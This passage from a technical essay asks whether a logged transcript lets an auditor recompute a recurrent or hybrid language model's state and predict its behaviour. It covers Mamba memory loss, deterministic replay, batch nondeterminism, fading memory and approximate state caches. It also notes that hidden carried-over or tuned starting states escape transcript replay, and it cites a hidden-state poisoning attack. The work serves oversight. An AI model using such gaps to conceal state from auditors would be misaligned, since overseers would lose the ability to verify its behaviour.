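error > 1 - |S| / D^L
```

The same count limits backward recovery. A state of B bits has at most 2^B values, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n texts of n tokens. Two texts must share a state as soon as V^n exceeds 2^B, which happens when n is greater than B / log2(V). For the 49.1 MiB checkpoint of Qwen3.5-4B, with about 18 bits per token (a vocabulary of roughly 250,000), the calculation is:

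```
B = 49.1 x 1,048,576 x 8 = about 4.1 x 10^8 bits
n = 4.1 x 10^8 / 18      = about 23 million tokens
```

Collisions are therefore certain only among texts longer than about 23 million tokens. A 100,000-token conversation needs at most 1.8 million bits, less than half a percent of what the state could hold. Storing the state in 16-bit rather than 32-bit numbers would roughly halve the limit, but it would still be far longer than an ordinary conversation.

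The count gives a much lower limit for the hidden states in the injectivity theorem. A vector of 4,096 numbers, a common size in models with about 8 billion parameters, holds 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. At 18 bits per token, some prompts of about 3,650 tokens must share a last hidden state. The theorem avoids this limit only by assuming that numbers have unlimited digits, and the searches found no collisions because they covered a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A transformer's KV cache has no such limit because it grows with the text.

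Two texts shorter than the limit can still end in the same state, as in the cup example. The count shows only that the state is large enough to hold texts of ordinary length. If a model loses text at those lengths, the cause must be what its layers write to the state and how quickly that information decays.

### What Mamba models lose at ordinary lengths

Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba models of similar sizes, which use the predecessor of the Mamba-2 layer and have no attention. Both families were trained on the same text, and the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting it. The researchers gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. Pythia was also much better at repeating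 passages of ordinary text. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, even the largest Mamba model failed to copy any passage of 300 tokens.

These models are old and fairly small, but they did not fail for lack of storage capacity. Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba states had enough bits to store the text. They calculate that even 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

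A model that fails to repeat a text may still have it in its state. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tested the state more directly in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*. They ran a pre-trained Mamba model over a text, copied its final state into a second Mamba model, and trained the second model to write out the original text. They kept the first model's weights fixed and trained a separate second model for each text length from 4 to 256 tokens.

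For the smallest Mamba model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between original and reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. In 256-token passages of news text, its reconstructions left out 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of the tokens in organizations' names. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, these rates fell to 22.7% and 12.3%. At 256 tokens, the smallest model scored 69.7 on web pages but 41.6 on mathematics problems, and it scored lower on tweets in African American English (59.7) than on matching tweets in Standard American English (65.3).

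The counting bound can't explain these losses. The smallest model's recurrent state contains about 590,000 values, or 9.4 million bits at 16 bits each, while 256 tokens from its vocabulary of about 50,000 need only about 4,000 bits. Hossain and colleagues suggest training is part of the cause. In a sample of text like Mamba's training data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each distinct determiner, such as "the". The reconstructions omitted numbers most often and determiners least often. This is a correlation across a few word classes, and the researchers could not run the same check for dialects.

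Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors may come from the second model. It had learned to write ordinary text, which may partly explain its score of only 0.5 on random numbers. The results therefore set a lower limit on what the state contains, and a better second model might extract more.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, named the person before showing the phone book, so the model only had to store one ten-digit number, about 33 bits. They tested two Mamba-2 models without attention layers, one from NVIDIA with 8 billion parameters and one from Mistral AI with 7.3 billion. The NVIDIA model's state contains about 59 million numbers, but its accuracy still fell as the phone book grew towards 200 entries. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled its accuracy on long phone books.

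The cause is the gate that sets Mamba-2's decay factor. A high gate value fades the old state more and writes the new token more strongly. Yarden and colleagues recorded the gate values for the number's ten digits in a run with the "target" label, then used them in a run without it, which raised accuracy almost to the labelled level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the unlabelled level. Multiplying the gates for the correct digits by a constant made accuracy almost perfect.

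Each layer computes its gates from its own representation of the current token. With the label, a simple classifier could identify the right entry from that representation after one or two layers. Without the label, this took nearly ten layers, and the gates adjusted several layers later still. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already processed it with poorly set gates.

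Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies in training or in how Mamba-2 computes its gates. Earlier work by Jelassi and colleagues suggests that training matters. They trained small Mamba models specifically to look up an item named at the start, and the models did so perfectly, even on inputs longer than those in training.

Decay also removes old text from the recurrent states of hybrid models. Liu and colleagues rebuilt these states in three hybrids using only a sample of recent layer inputs, and the models kept 91.4% to 100% of their usual scores on average. The models' attention layers still had the complete KV cache.

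### Checking a transcript against a saved state

Compression limits what an auditor can read out of a state, but it does not by itself prevent the auditor from computing that state from a transcript. Replaying the transcript will produce the same matrix, so the auditor doesn't need to extract the phone number from it. The replayed matrix will lack the same information that the gates failed to store in the original, and the model's next answer will be wrong in the same way.

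When an operator hands over both a transcript and a saved state, an auditor can replay the transcript and compare the resulting state with the saved one. If the system allows exact replay, a mismatch proves that the transcript is incomplete or altered, or that the state came from somewhere else. A match is weaker evidence about the past, because an altered transcript could lead to the same state. For example, the operator might have changed an early entry that the layers had since overwritten. Either transcript would still work equally well for predicting what the model will do next, provided that the KV cache and everything else the model carries forward also match.

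## The argument that a transcript specifies behaviour

An auditor can compute a model's state from its transcript, and from that state the probabilities for its next token, if four premises hold:

1. The log contains every input since the state last had a known value.
2. The auditor knows that starting state and the model's slow weights.
3. The update is deterministic, so the same state and input always give the same new state.
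4. The replay does the same arithmetic as the original run, or the differences stay too small to matter.

Here, the state is everything the model carries from one token to the next. Depending on the design, it includes recurrent matrices, filter windows, the KV cache, fast weights, an optimizer's momentum and the tokens of an unfinished chunk. The inputs include any choice the serving software makes that affects an update, such as where it places chunk boundaries.

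### The induction over tokens

Let h_t be the state after token t, x_t the input at that step, w the slow weights and p_t the distribution for the next token. One function, F, updates the state, and another, G, produces the distribution:

```
h_t = F(w, h_(t-1), x_t)
p_t = G(w, h_(t-1), x_t)
```

The replay produces its own states, h'_0, h'_1 and so on. They equal the original states for the following reasons:

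1. Before the first token, h'_0 = h_0, because the auditor knows the starting state.
2. Suppose the states agree after token t-1. The log supplies the same x_t, and the auditor has the same w. F has only one result for these arguments, and the replay computes it with the same arithmetic, so h'_t = h_t.
3. G has the same arguments too, so p'_t = p_t.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 extends the agreement from each token to the next, up to the end of the transcript.

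The proof sets no limit on how much F forgets, so it covers a lossy state as well as a KV cache.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an induction of the same kind for two copies of a model. If the copies have the same weights, context and decoding software, and their random number generators are synchronized, both copies produce the same text. Hydari and Iqbal warn that the proof assumes equal contexts lead to equal scores, which may not hold on a commercial server.

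Liu and colleagues write a recurrent layer's state as a deterministic function of the layer's inputs, with the state starting at zero. Wang and Wang checked this by recomputing states from a saved copy and a log of layer inputs, and the results matched an uninterrupted pass bit for bit. But they took those inputs from the original run, so the test doesn't cover the attention and MLP layers, which an auditor would also have to rerun.

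The induction needs exact equality. If the arithmetic differs slightly, the auditor needs a limit on how far the two states can drift apart. Let e_t be the size of the difference after token t. Suppose that each step adds at most r of new rounding error and multiplies the existing difference by at most g:

```
e_t <= g e_(t-1) + r
```

If g is 0.9, the difference never exceeds 10r. If g is 1.01, the upper bound on the difference after 1,000 tokens is about 2 million times r, which is too large to be useful.

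In a single Mamba-2 layer with identical inputs, g is below 1 because decay shrinks the old state and any error in it. The same is true of Gated DeltaNet if its keys have length 1. In a full model, an error in one layer also changes the inputs to the layers above, so the formula for one layer doesn't determine whether errors fade or grow.

### Three strengths of "specify"

A transcript might specify the exact text a model writes next, the next-token distribution, or only the rate of some behaviour, such as how often the model would delete a file without permission.

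When tokens are sampled, a transcript can't determine the exact text a model will produce next, because even the model's exact state gives only the probabilities for the next token. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These probabilities divide the range from 0 to 1 into four parts. The computer generates a number in that range and picks the token whose part contains it. If the number is 0.45, the computer always picks the third token, so a log that included the random number generator's seed would supply the missing information.

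In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used shared seeds to check whether a provider had run the model it advertised. The verifier feeds the provider's whole text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed would have picked at each position. More than 98% of these tokens matched the provider's. But if each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, a copy that wrote its own 100-token answer would reproduce the original in full only about 13% of the time.

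The induction gives the next-token distribution. An auditor who can compute this distribution after any continuation can, in principle, find the rate of a behaviour by adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that contain the behaviour. In practice, the auditor would restore the state, sample many continuations and count how many contain it.

Models with different distributions can also have the same rate. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two answers can be worded differently but equivalent for the task, while changing a few tokens can make a customer-support agent escalate a case instead of looking up an order.

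The strength an audit needs depends on its purpose. An auditor checking a provider's honesty benefits from exact tokens, since a shared seed leaves the provider almost no room to deviate. Someone investigating an incident needs the distribution at the moment the model went wrong, to learn whether the harmful action was likely or rare. An auditor predicting conduct needs only the rate, but it must be accurate when the behaviour is rare. An error of a tenth of a percentage point is harmless if the model misbehaves in 20% of runs, but it could double a rate of one in a thousand.

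### Transformers need the same premises

None of the four premises mentions recurrence, and the transcript leaves out a transformer's KV cache too. If the log omits the system prompt, or the provider has changed the weights, the auditor will compute the wrong cache. On this view, recurrent models pose no new problem.

The objection is strongest on arithmetic, because ordinary transformers can give different outputs for the same prompt. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a transformer from Alibaba. The model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely token. The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The runs diverged at the next token, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York"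 and 8 in "New York City".

The main cause is that servers process many users' requests together in a batch. Kernels, the routines that run on the graphics processor, add numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers. With one request, the kernel splits the work between two parts of the processor and computes (a+b)+(c+d). With four requests, each part already has enough work, so the kernel adds each request's numbers in sequence, as ((a+b)+c)+d.

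The computer rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In Thinking Machines Lab's extreme example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A user can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these kernels raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

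Others have tried to make reproducible generation faster. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists six schemes for making text models reproducible. One of them, *LLM-42* (2026), generates tokens quickly, checks them with a slower deterministic calculation and discards those that fail. CoRun keeps the fast kernels but processes each prompt alone and fills every decode batch up to a fixed size. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels.

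Zhao and colleagues also prove by induction that a request's output under CoRun doesn't depend on which other requests run beside it. Their test covered only 32 prompts on each of three models, with at most 8 tokens per answer, so most of the support for the guarantee comes from the proof. The proof defines the state as the text so far, the KV cache and the sampling settings. Extending the proof to a hybrid model would mean adding the recurrent state to that definition and checking the kernels that update it.

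*BlockLock* (2026) compared runs under 1,316 configurations with a single processor. With standard batching, the texts agreed in 52.6% of comparisons, but the scores for the 20 leading tokens agreed in only 35.9%. Matching text is therefore weak evidence of a matching state. CoRun and BlockLock's own methods reached 100% on both measures.

BlockLock also reports variation that batch size can't explain. Qwen3-8B's results varied between repetitions even when it ran alone at a fixed input size and always chose the most likely token, because the software had selected a nondeterministic attention kernel. Thinking Machines Lab had described a transformer's calculations as deterministic if the server receives exactly the same requests. That is evidently true of most kernels but not all, so a transformer can violate the premise that updates are deterministic as well as the premise that the arithmetic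 matches.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. The results above support this for a fixed machine and fixed software. They don't show that an auditor with different hardware can reproduce a run exactly, and Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version and number format from their guarantee. LLM-42 suggests that the overhead of deterministic inference may be why operators mostly reserve it for debugging and verification.

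### Why replay varies less than fresh generation

Thinking Machines Lab generated new text in every run. Once one run had chosen "New York City", all its later tokens were conditioned on a different text. An auditor's replay uses the logged tokens, so a near-tie that would have gone the other way can't change the text. The replayed state will still contain small numerical differences. The 98% match that Karvonen and colleagues found comes from this kind of replay.

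Whether such differences matter depends on how much they can change the rate of a behaviour. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero when they are equal. Over a continuation of n tokens, the divergences at each token add up. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits how far the rate of any behaviour can differ:

```
difference in rate <= square root of (n x average KL per token / 2)
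```

Thinking Machines Lab measured a KL divergence of around 0.001 between the same model run in text-generation software and in training software. If that is the average per token, the rate could differ by up to 10 percentage points over 20 tokens and 32 points over 200, while the inequality sets no limit over 2,000 tokens.

These are worst cases, in which every small difference favours the same behaviour. Nothing obvious would make rounding errors do that, so the real effect is probably much smaller. An auditor who relies on approximate replay still has to measure the effect, because small divergences at each token can add up to a large one over a long answer.

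### A cache entry is written once

One reply to the objection is that the two kinds of memory treat errors differently. A KV entry never changes once written, whereas a recurrent layer produces a new state at every decode step, as *DeltaLog* (2026) describes. Some systems delay writing the new state to memory. *SketchSSM* (2026) notes that ReplaySSM, Liou and colleagues' method, collects several steps' keys and values before it updates the stored matrix. Even then, the state defined by the model's formula changes at every token.

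When an auditor replays a fixed text through a 32-layer transformer, a rounding error in the first layer can pass through at most 31 more layers before it reaches an output, however long the text is. In a recurrent layer, an error can pass through another update for every later token, or up to 100,000 updates in a 100,000-token conversation. Each update can make the error larger or smaller. Decay and overwriting remove errors along with old content, whereas a transformer's cache keeps the error in an old entry.

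The cache also makes a mismatch easier to locate. An auditor who has the original cache can compare it with the replayed one entry by entry and find the first token where they differ. Comparing a recurrent layer's original and replayed final matrices shows that there is a mismatch but not where it began, unless the operator saved state checkpoints along the way.

Neither point undermines the induction, because it allows the state to change completely at every step. Rewriting the state makes the premise about arithmetic harder to check and perhaps harder to satisfy, but this is only a difference of degree.

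### Text that has left the input

The more serious reply concerns text that the model read earlier but no longer receives. Operators usually send a transformer all the text it will use with each request. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the model as a memory-less function from a prompt to an answer. A user who wants the model to consider an earlier exchange has to send it again. *Position* (2025) also calls language models stateless, in contrast to traditional software agents, whose state changes over time.

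If the operator runs a transformer this way, the log of the latest request is complete by itself. Text that the operator has cut from the prompt can affect the answer only indirectly, through earlier replies that reflect it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which is about erasing what a model was told, therefore tracks which replies had a given message in their context. Those replies are text, though, and any that influence the next answer are in the prompt, where the auditor can read them.

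When an operator deletes text from a transformer's context, the shortened transcript determines the model's state only if the server rebuilds the cache from it. If the server deletes some cache entries and keeps the rest, the entries for later text still reflect the deleted text, because the model computed them while it could attend to that text. A transformer's state can therefore also depend on text missing from the transcript, but only if the operator edits the cache.

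A recurrent state routinely carries such history. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which the past can affect the next prediction through both the text in the context and a persistent state. An observation missing from the context can still affect a later prediction through the state.

Suppose the operator's log omits the first token of the earlier cup example, which put the cup in the pantry. When queried for the cup's location, the original Mamba-2 layer returns (1, 6), but the auditor's replay returns (0, 6), because the original layer's state keeps a trace of the missing token. Gated DeltaNet with a write strength of 1 keeps no such trace, so it returns (0, 6) in both the original run and the replay.

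If the operator sends a recurrent model the complete text with every request, and the server starts from zero or from a state it saved for exactly the same opening text, the log is as complete as a transformer's. The two designs differ in kind only when the operator carries the state forward and stops supplying the text that produced it. Being able to do this is one of the attractions of a fixed-size state, because the operator no longer has to store or process the old text.

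*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three places where a deployed system keeps information: the weights, the current prompt, and external stores such as logs and user profiles. It argues that "stateless" means only that the weights stay fixed during use. A recurrent state carried over without the text that produced it would be a fourth place, and an auditor who inspected only the other three would miss it.

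### Two copies with the same transcript

Two copies of a recurrent model with the same slow weights, running on identical machines, can start in different states. One might start with a state of zero, and the other with a state left over from an earlier conversation that nobody logged. If both then read the same text and happen to write the same reply, an auditor will see identical transcripts even though the models' next answers may differ.

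If the second copy's Mamba-2 matrix in the cup example starts with an 8 instead of a 0 in its top left corner, the three tokens each halve that number, leaving 1 at the end. A query for the cup's location then returns (1, 6) from the first copy and (2, 6) from the second. After ten more tokens with the same decay and no further writes to that column, the starting state's contribution shrinks to about 0.001. With a decay factor of 0.999 instead of 0.5, more than a third of the original 8 would remain after 1,000 tokens. The starting state therefore matters for as long as the layer retains it, and the transcript does not show how long that is.

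A transcript also doesn't fix a transformer's state if the cache is not empty at the start, but the extra entries are easy to notice. If the cache has 5,000 entries and the transcript has 3,000 tokens, anyone with access to the server's memory can tell that 2,000 tokens are missing from the transcript. A recurrent matrix, by contrast, is the same size whether or not anything came before the transcript. In a hybrid model, the attention layers' cache shows that tokens are missing, if the operator kept it along with the recurrent state.

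In *Transfiver*, Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) propose an architecture in which users can see and edit everything the model remembers about them. They require that two copies with the same saved state produce the same distribution of behaviour for any future input. If the distributions differ, some information must be stored elsewhere. To test this, Park, Yoon and Lim suggest saving the state, restoring it in a fresh process and checking that the same input and random numbers give the same result.

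Park and colleagues argue that none of transformers, recurrent models, retrieval systems or agent software guarantees that the state a user can see is the only one affecting future answers. Their position is closer to saying that recurrent models pose no new problem than that they differ in kind, although they consider the existing problem serious. Their requirement is a design goal that they have tried only in a small implementation. But it applies to any model, and it gives an auditor who suspects hidden state something to test.

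The induction assumes that the auditor knows the model's starting state. The auditor in the thought experiment didn't know the second copy's starting state, so the experiment doesn't refute the induction, but it does show that a transcript can't confirm the starting state. The auditor has to get it from the operator or from a rule that every conversation begins at a published value. A test-time-training model that resets for each sequence can follow such a rule, but one that keeps what it learned starts each conversation in the state where the last one ended.

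| Premise | Transformer | Recurrent model | Test-time training, reset for each sequence | Learning kept between conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete log | The latest request is enough if it contains all the text and the server builds the cache from it | Every input since the last reset or saved state | Every input since the reset, plus chunk boundaries and update settings | Every conversation that changed the weights, or a saved copy of the changed weights |
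| 2. Known starting state and slow weights | Empty cache and the released weights | Usually zero, but an operator can load an earlier state | The trained starting values of the fast weights | Different for each conversation, and unknown unless someone saved it |
| 3. Deterministic update | True of most kernels, but not all | The same, unless the software rounds at random | The same, provided the update makes no random choices | The same, but every past update has to meet the condition |
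| 4. Matching or close arithmetic | Exact with special software on the same hardware, otherwise approximate | Errors can pass through an update at every token | Errors also change the weights that compute later updates | Errors can carry over from one conversation to the next |

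## Starting states and history missing from the log

An auditor who doesn't know a recurrent model's starting state, or who has only the end of a transcript, may still be able to compute a nearly correct state, because the influence of the starting state and earlier text gradually fades. The faster it fades, the less of the log the auditor needs. The rate varies greatly between parts of the same model and also depends on the text.

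### How fast one layer forgets

Suppose two copies of a single Mamba-2 layer start in different states, S_0 and S'_0, and then receive identical inputs. They compute the same decay factors and write the same content. Subtracting one state from the other cancels the writes, which leaves only the starting difference multiplied by every decay factor since:

```
S_n - S'_n = (a_1 x a_2 x ... x a_n) (S_0 - S'_0)
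```

This follows from Wang and Wang's formula for computing a later state from a saved one. The table shows the result when the decay factor is the same at every token.

| Decay factor | Share of the difference left after 1,000 tokens | Tokens until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | practically none | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | about 460 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | about 4,600 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | about 46,000 |

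With a decay factor of 0.99, a page or two of text removes almost all of the starting difference, but with 0.9999 it takes around a hundred pages. In a Gated DeltaNet layer whose keys have length 1, erasing can only make the difference shrink faster.

### Why stacked layers forget more slowly

The formula assumes identical inputs, which only the lowest recurrent layer is sure to receive. An error in that layer's state changes the inputs to the layers above, so new errors can enter their states while old ones fade.

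Suppose two stacked layers both have a decay factor of 0.99, and only the lower one starts with an error, of size 1. Suppose also that whatever error remains in the lower layer adds an equal error to the upper layer's next write. After n tokens, the two errors are:

```
lower layer:  0.99^n
upper layer:  n x 0.99^n
```

The upper layer's error grows to about 37 near token 100, then shrinks. After 1,000 tokens it is still 0.043, 1,000 times the lower layer's error. In a real model, the upper layer's decay factors would also differ between the two copies, so even this formula would be too simple.

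In a hybrid model, the attention layers can preserve an error after it has faded from the recurrent states. They compute keys and values for the first tokens of the log while the recurrent states are still wrong, and these entries stay in the KV cache, where any later token can attend to them.

For a hybrid model with full attention, the auditor needs a log of the text back to the first token in the cache, because the attention layers need an entry for every token they can attend to. A shorter log could be enough only for a model without attention, or for one whose attention covers a limited window.

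### Fading memory and the echo state property

Engineers and neural network researchers studied this kind of forgetting long before language models. *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series* (Boyd and Chua, 1985) considers systems that turn one signal into another and whose dependence on old inputs fades. It proves that a linear system with a finite number of state variables, followed by a nonlinear readout, can approximate any such system whose behaviour doesn't change over time. The approximation holds for all time, while earlier results of this type held only over finite stretches.

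Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, defines a network as having echo states if an infinite history of inputs is compatible with only one current state. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) describes the same property by comparing two runs. If both receive the same inputs, their states grow ever closer, whatever states they started from. An auditor can test this by replaying one log from two very different starting states and comparing the results.

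Jaeger relied on the property when he started a 100-unit network from zero, ran it for 300 steps and discarded the first 100, by which point the effects of the starting state had died out. He also proved that, in a network with echo states, knowing the recent inputs to a certain precision is enough to know the current state to a similar precision. An auditor with an incomplete log could likewise treat its first part as a warm-up and trust only the later states.

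Jaeger's definition excludes networks that feed their outputs back into their state. A language model does this when it generates text, but a replay takes its input from the logged tokens, so the definition can still apply to a replay.

Even with proof that a model has either property, an auditor would not know how much log to keep. *Echo state networks are universal* (2018) points out that the fading memory property does not indicate how fast a system forgets. Layers with decay factors of 0.9 and 0.9999 both have the property, though the second forgets much more slowly.

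*Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025) notes that a system can forget its inputs at a steady geometric rate and still depend on its starting state indefinitely. So an experiment showing that text from 10,000 tokens ago no longer affects a model's output doesn't prove that an unusual starting state has stopped affecting it.

Whether a network forgets its starting state can depend on its inputs. Jaeger describes a network with a single unit that multiplies its old value by 2, adds the input and squashes the sum into the range from -1 to 1. If the inputs are all zero, the unit settles near one of two values, depending on where it started. If the inputs are between 3 and 4, it forgets where it started. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers compute their decay factors from the tokens they read, so their rate of forgetting also varies with the text. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester found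 that some short inputs can erase much of what a Mamba state held (*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, 2026).

### How long trained models remember

Khilar (2026), in *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches*, measured the decay factors of five small models. For each number in the state, Khilar calculated a time constant, 1/(1 - a), where a is its typical decay factor. A decay factor of 0.99 gives a time constant of 100 steps. Most entries forget within a few tokens, but every model also has some that last much longer:

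| Model | Entries with a time constant of 100 steps or more | 1,000 steps or more |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 14.9% | 2.1% |
| Mamba-1 370M | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| Mamba-2 130M | 23.4% | 4.5% |
| Granite 4.0-H 350M | 14.6% | 0.5% |
| Granite 4.0-H 1B | 15.5% | 4.6% |

An entry with a time constant of 1,000 steps still keeps 37% of its old content after 1,000 tokens. Some entries may take far longer to lose their old content, since the last column has no upper limit. In the larger Granite model, nearly one entry in twenty would keep a substantial part of a wrong starting value after a replay of 1,000 tokens.

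The figures come from each model's average gate settings over a few sample texts, so entries could clear faster or slower on a particular text. They also describe each layer in isolation and don't measure how much the entries affect the output. The largest of the five models has about a billion parameters, and production models may differ.

Memory length also depends on training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) measured how strongly tokens at different distances affect a model's output, which it calls Effective Remembrance. It then trained models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, using starting states that they could reach while reading text instead of always using a zero state. Afterwards, distant tokens had less influence on the output, and the models could handle texts longer than those they had been trained on. An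 auditor therefore can't assume that a model forgets at the same rate after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning was slight.

### Rebuilding a state from recent text

Two caching methods keep the complete KV cache but discard the recurrent states. When a new request repeats an earlier text, the server sets the recurrent state to zero and rebuilds it from recent layer inputs, so the model loses the older part of its recurrent history.

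Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Replay*, rebuilt the state from the last 5% or 10% of the text. They also ran a version that left the recurrent state at zero and rebuilt nothing. These are the average scores on RULER, the set of synthetic long-text tasks, at lengths of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens:

| Model | Full history | State left at zero | Last 5% | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.987 | 0.299 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
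| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.960 | 0.415 | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 0.812 | 0.215 | 0.756 | 0.785 |

The recurrent state clearly matters, since scores fall sharply without it even though the attention layers still have every token. The drop varies by task. With its state set to zero, Qwen3.6-27B still found a hidden fact about 90% of the time, which attention can do by looking it up. But its score on variable tracking, where the model has to follow a chain of assignments from one variable to another, fell from 1.000 to 0.060 or less. Most of what the state contributes on these tasks comes from recent text. Across RULER and LongBench, replaying the last 5% or 10% of the text preserved 92.8% to 99.9% of the usual average scores.

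SuffixReplay, the later method by Liu and colleagues, stores less. It keeps the layer inputs for only the last 4 of every 64 tokens and replays a limited number of these samples. With 128 samples spread over the last 2,048 tokens, the two Qwen models averaged 99.1% or more of their usual scores. OLMo-Hybrid-7B needed 512 samples to average 95.9% on LongBench and 91.4% on RULER.

Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On variable tracking at 128,000 tokens, OLMo-Hybrid-7B kept 41.1% of its usual score with 16 samples and 81.7% with 512. Qwen3.5-4B kept 93.3% with 128 samples, and Qwen3.6-27B kept its full score with only 16. Models that use Gated DeltaNet can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on old recurrent content.

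Wang and Wang, who developed a competing method that restores exact states, found larger losses. On variable tracking with Qwen3.5-9B, SuffixReplay lost 13% to 17% of the usual accuracy at 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, even with 512 samples. Liu and colleagues had measured a loss of only 1.3% for Qwen3.5-4B at 32,000 tokens with 128 samples. The gap could come from the different models, or from Wang and Wang having to write their own version of SuffixReplay because its code was not public. Chance is an unlikely explanation because their test used 800 questions.

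Wang and Wang also compared the answers word for word, with the model always choosing the most likely token. Only 33% of SuffixReplay's answers were identical to vLLM's, while 92% of the answers from their own exact method were. A benchmark score can stay the same when the wording changes, so a high average score doesn't show that the next-token distributions are the same.

An auditor would also have less data than these experiments used. The stored layer inputs come from the original run, in which lower layers had already processed the whole text, so they carry information from tokens that the replay skips. An auditor who has lost the first 30,000 tokens of a transcript has no KV cache for them and no stored inputs. Recomputing the remaining text without its beginning would give different layer inputs from the first recovered token onward. The results show that recurrent states hold little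 of the old information needed for these tasks, but they don't show that a trimmed log would reproduce a model's behaviour.

### When a cache hit changes the state

On a server that uses SuffixReplay, the same text can lead to different states. When a user sends a new message in a long conversation, one of three things happens:

- If the recurrent state from the previous turn is still in memory, the server continues from it.
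- If that state is gone but the KV cache and the stored inputs remain, the server rebuilds an approximate state from the recent samples.
- If the cache doesn't have what the server needs, or the queue of pending work is full, the server processes the whole text again and gets the exact state.

Which of these happens depends largely on how much memory other users' requests are using. The transcript is identical in all three cases. An auditor who replays it from the beginning will reproduce the third case but may fail to reproduce the second. The approximation can also carry over to the next turn, because the state the server rebuilt may still be in memory.

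The log must therefore record whether the server found the text in its cache and where the match ended, because the match determines which samples the server replays. In the earlier induction, both facts are inputs to the update, even though they aren't tokens.

SGLang's ordinary cache restores saved copies of the state, so the problem arises only where an operator has installed an approximate cache, such as the add-on SuffixReplay. Besides SuffixReplay and Tail-Replay, there is LinearKV, a method described by Liu and colleagues. It reuses separate pieces of text and starts from recurrent states that the server cached for those pieces.

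### Learned starting states

Recurrent models almost always start from a zero state, but the architecture does not require it. *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV* (2025) notes that a developer can set an RWKV model's starting state to any value or learn one by further training. This technique, called state tuning, adjusts only the starting state and leaves the slow weights unchanged. *State Tuning* (2025) applies it to RWKV-7.

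*S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) shows that changing the starting state can substantially improve a modern hybrid model's performance. Qwen3.5-4B first wrote about 48 correct solutions to programming problems. Young then used gradient descent to find starting states for the model's 24 recurrent layers that made such solutions more likely. Training took three minutes on one graphics processor. On 84 other problems from HumanEval, a programming test, the share that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 48.8% to 72.2%. Falcon-H1-7B improved from 40.5% to 71.8%. The gains were much smaller on two mathematics tests, at 4.8 and 2.8 percentage points, and there was no gain in writing database queries.

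The tuned state is a file of about 48 MB. An auditor who compared the operator's weights with the released ones would find no difference, and the transcript would not show that the file had been used. Replaying the transcript from a zero state would therefore test a model that is noticeably worse at programming.

Young also ran the same prompts from the tuned state and from a zero state to measure how long the starting state's influence lasts. By the last prompt token, its influence on the next-token distribution had fallen to 0.03%, measured as a ratio of KL divergences. Yet in one run where the tuned state corrected 27 wrong answers, 23 of the corrected answers differed from the originals at the first character.

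Young's explanation is that a small bias survives in the state and is just large enough to change the model's first choice, which then changes the rest of the answer. That would require the model to be nearly undecided about the first token in most of the 27 cases, which seems unlikely. But the 0.03% is a ratio, and a small fraction of a large initial effect could still be a sizeable difference. Whatever the mechanism, an auditor shouldn't conclude that a starting state is harmless just because almost all of its measured influence has faded.

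Tuning only the first eight recurrent layers raised the HumanEval score by 23.8 points, about as much as tuning all 24, while tuning the last eight raised it by 13.1. This fits the earlier point about stacked layers, since a change near the bottom alters what every higher layer receives. The results come from a single run, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

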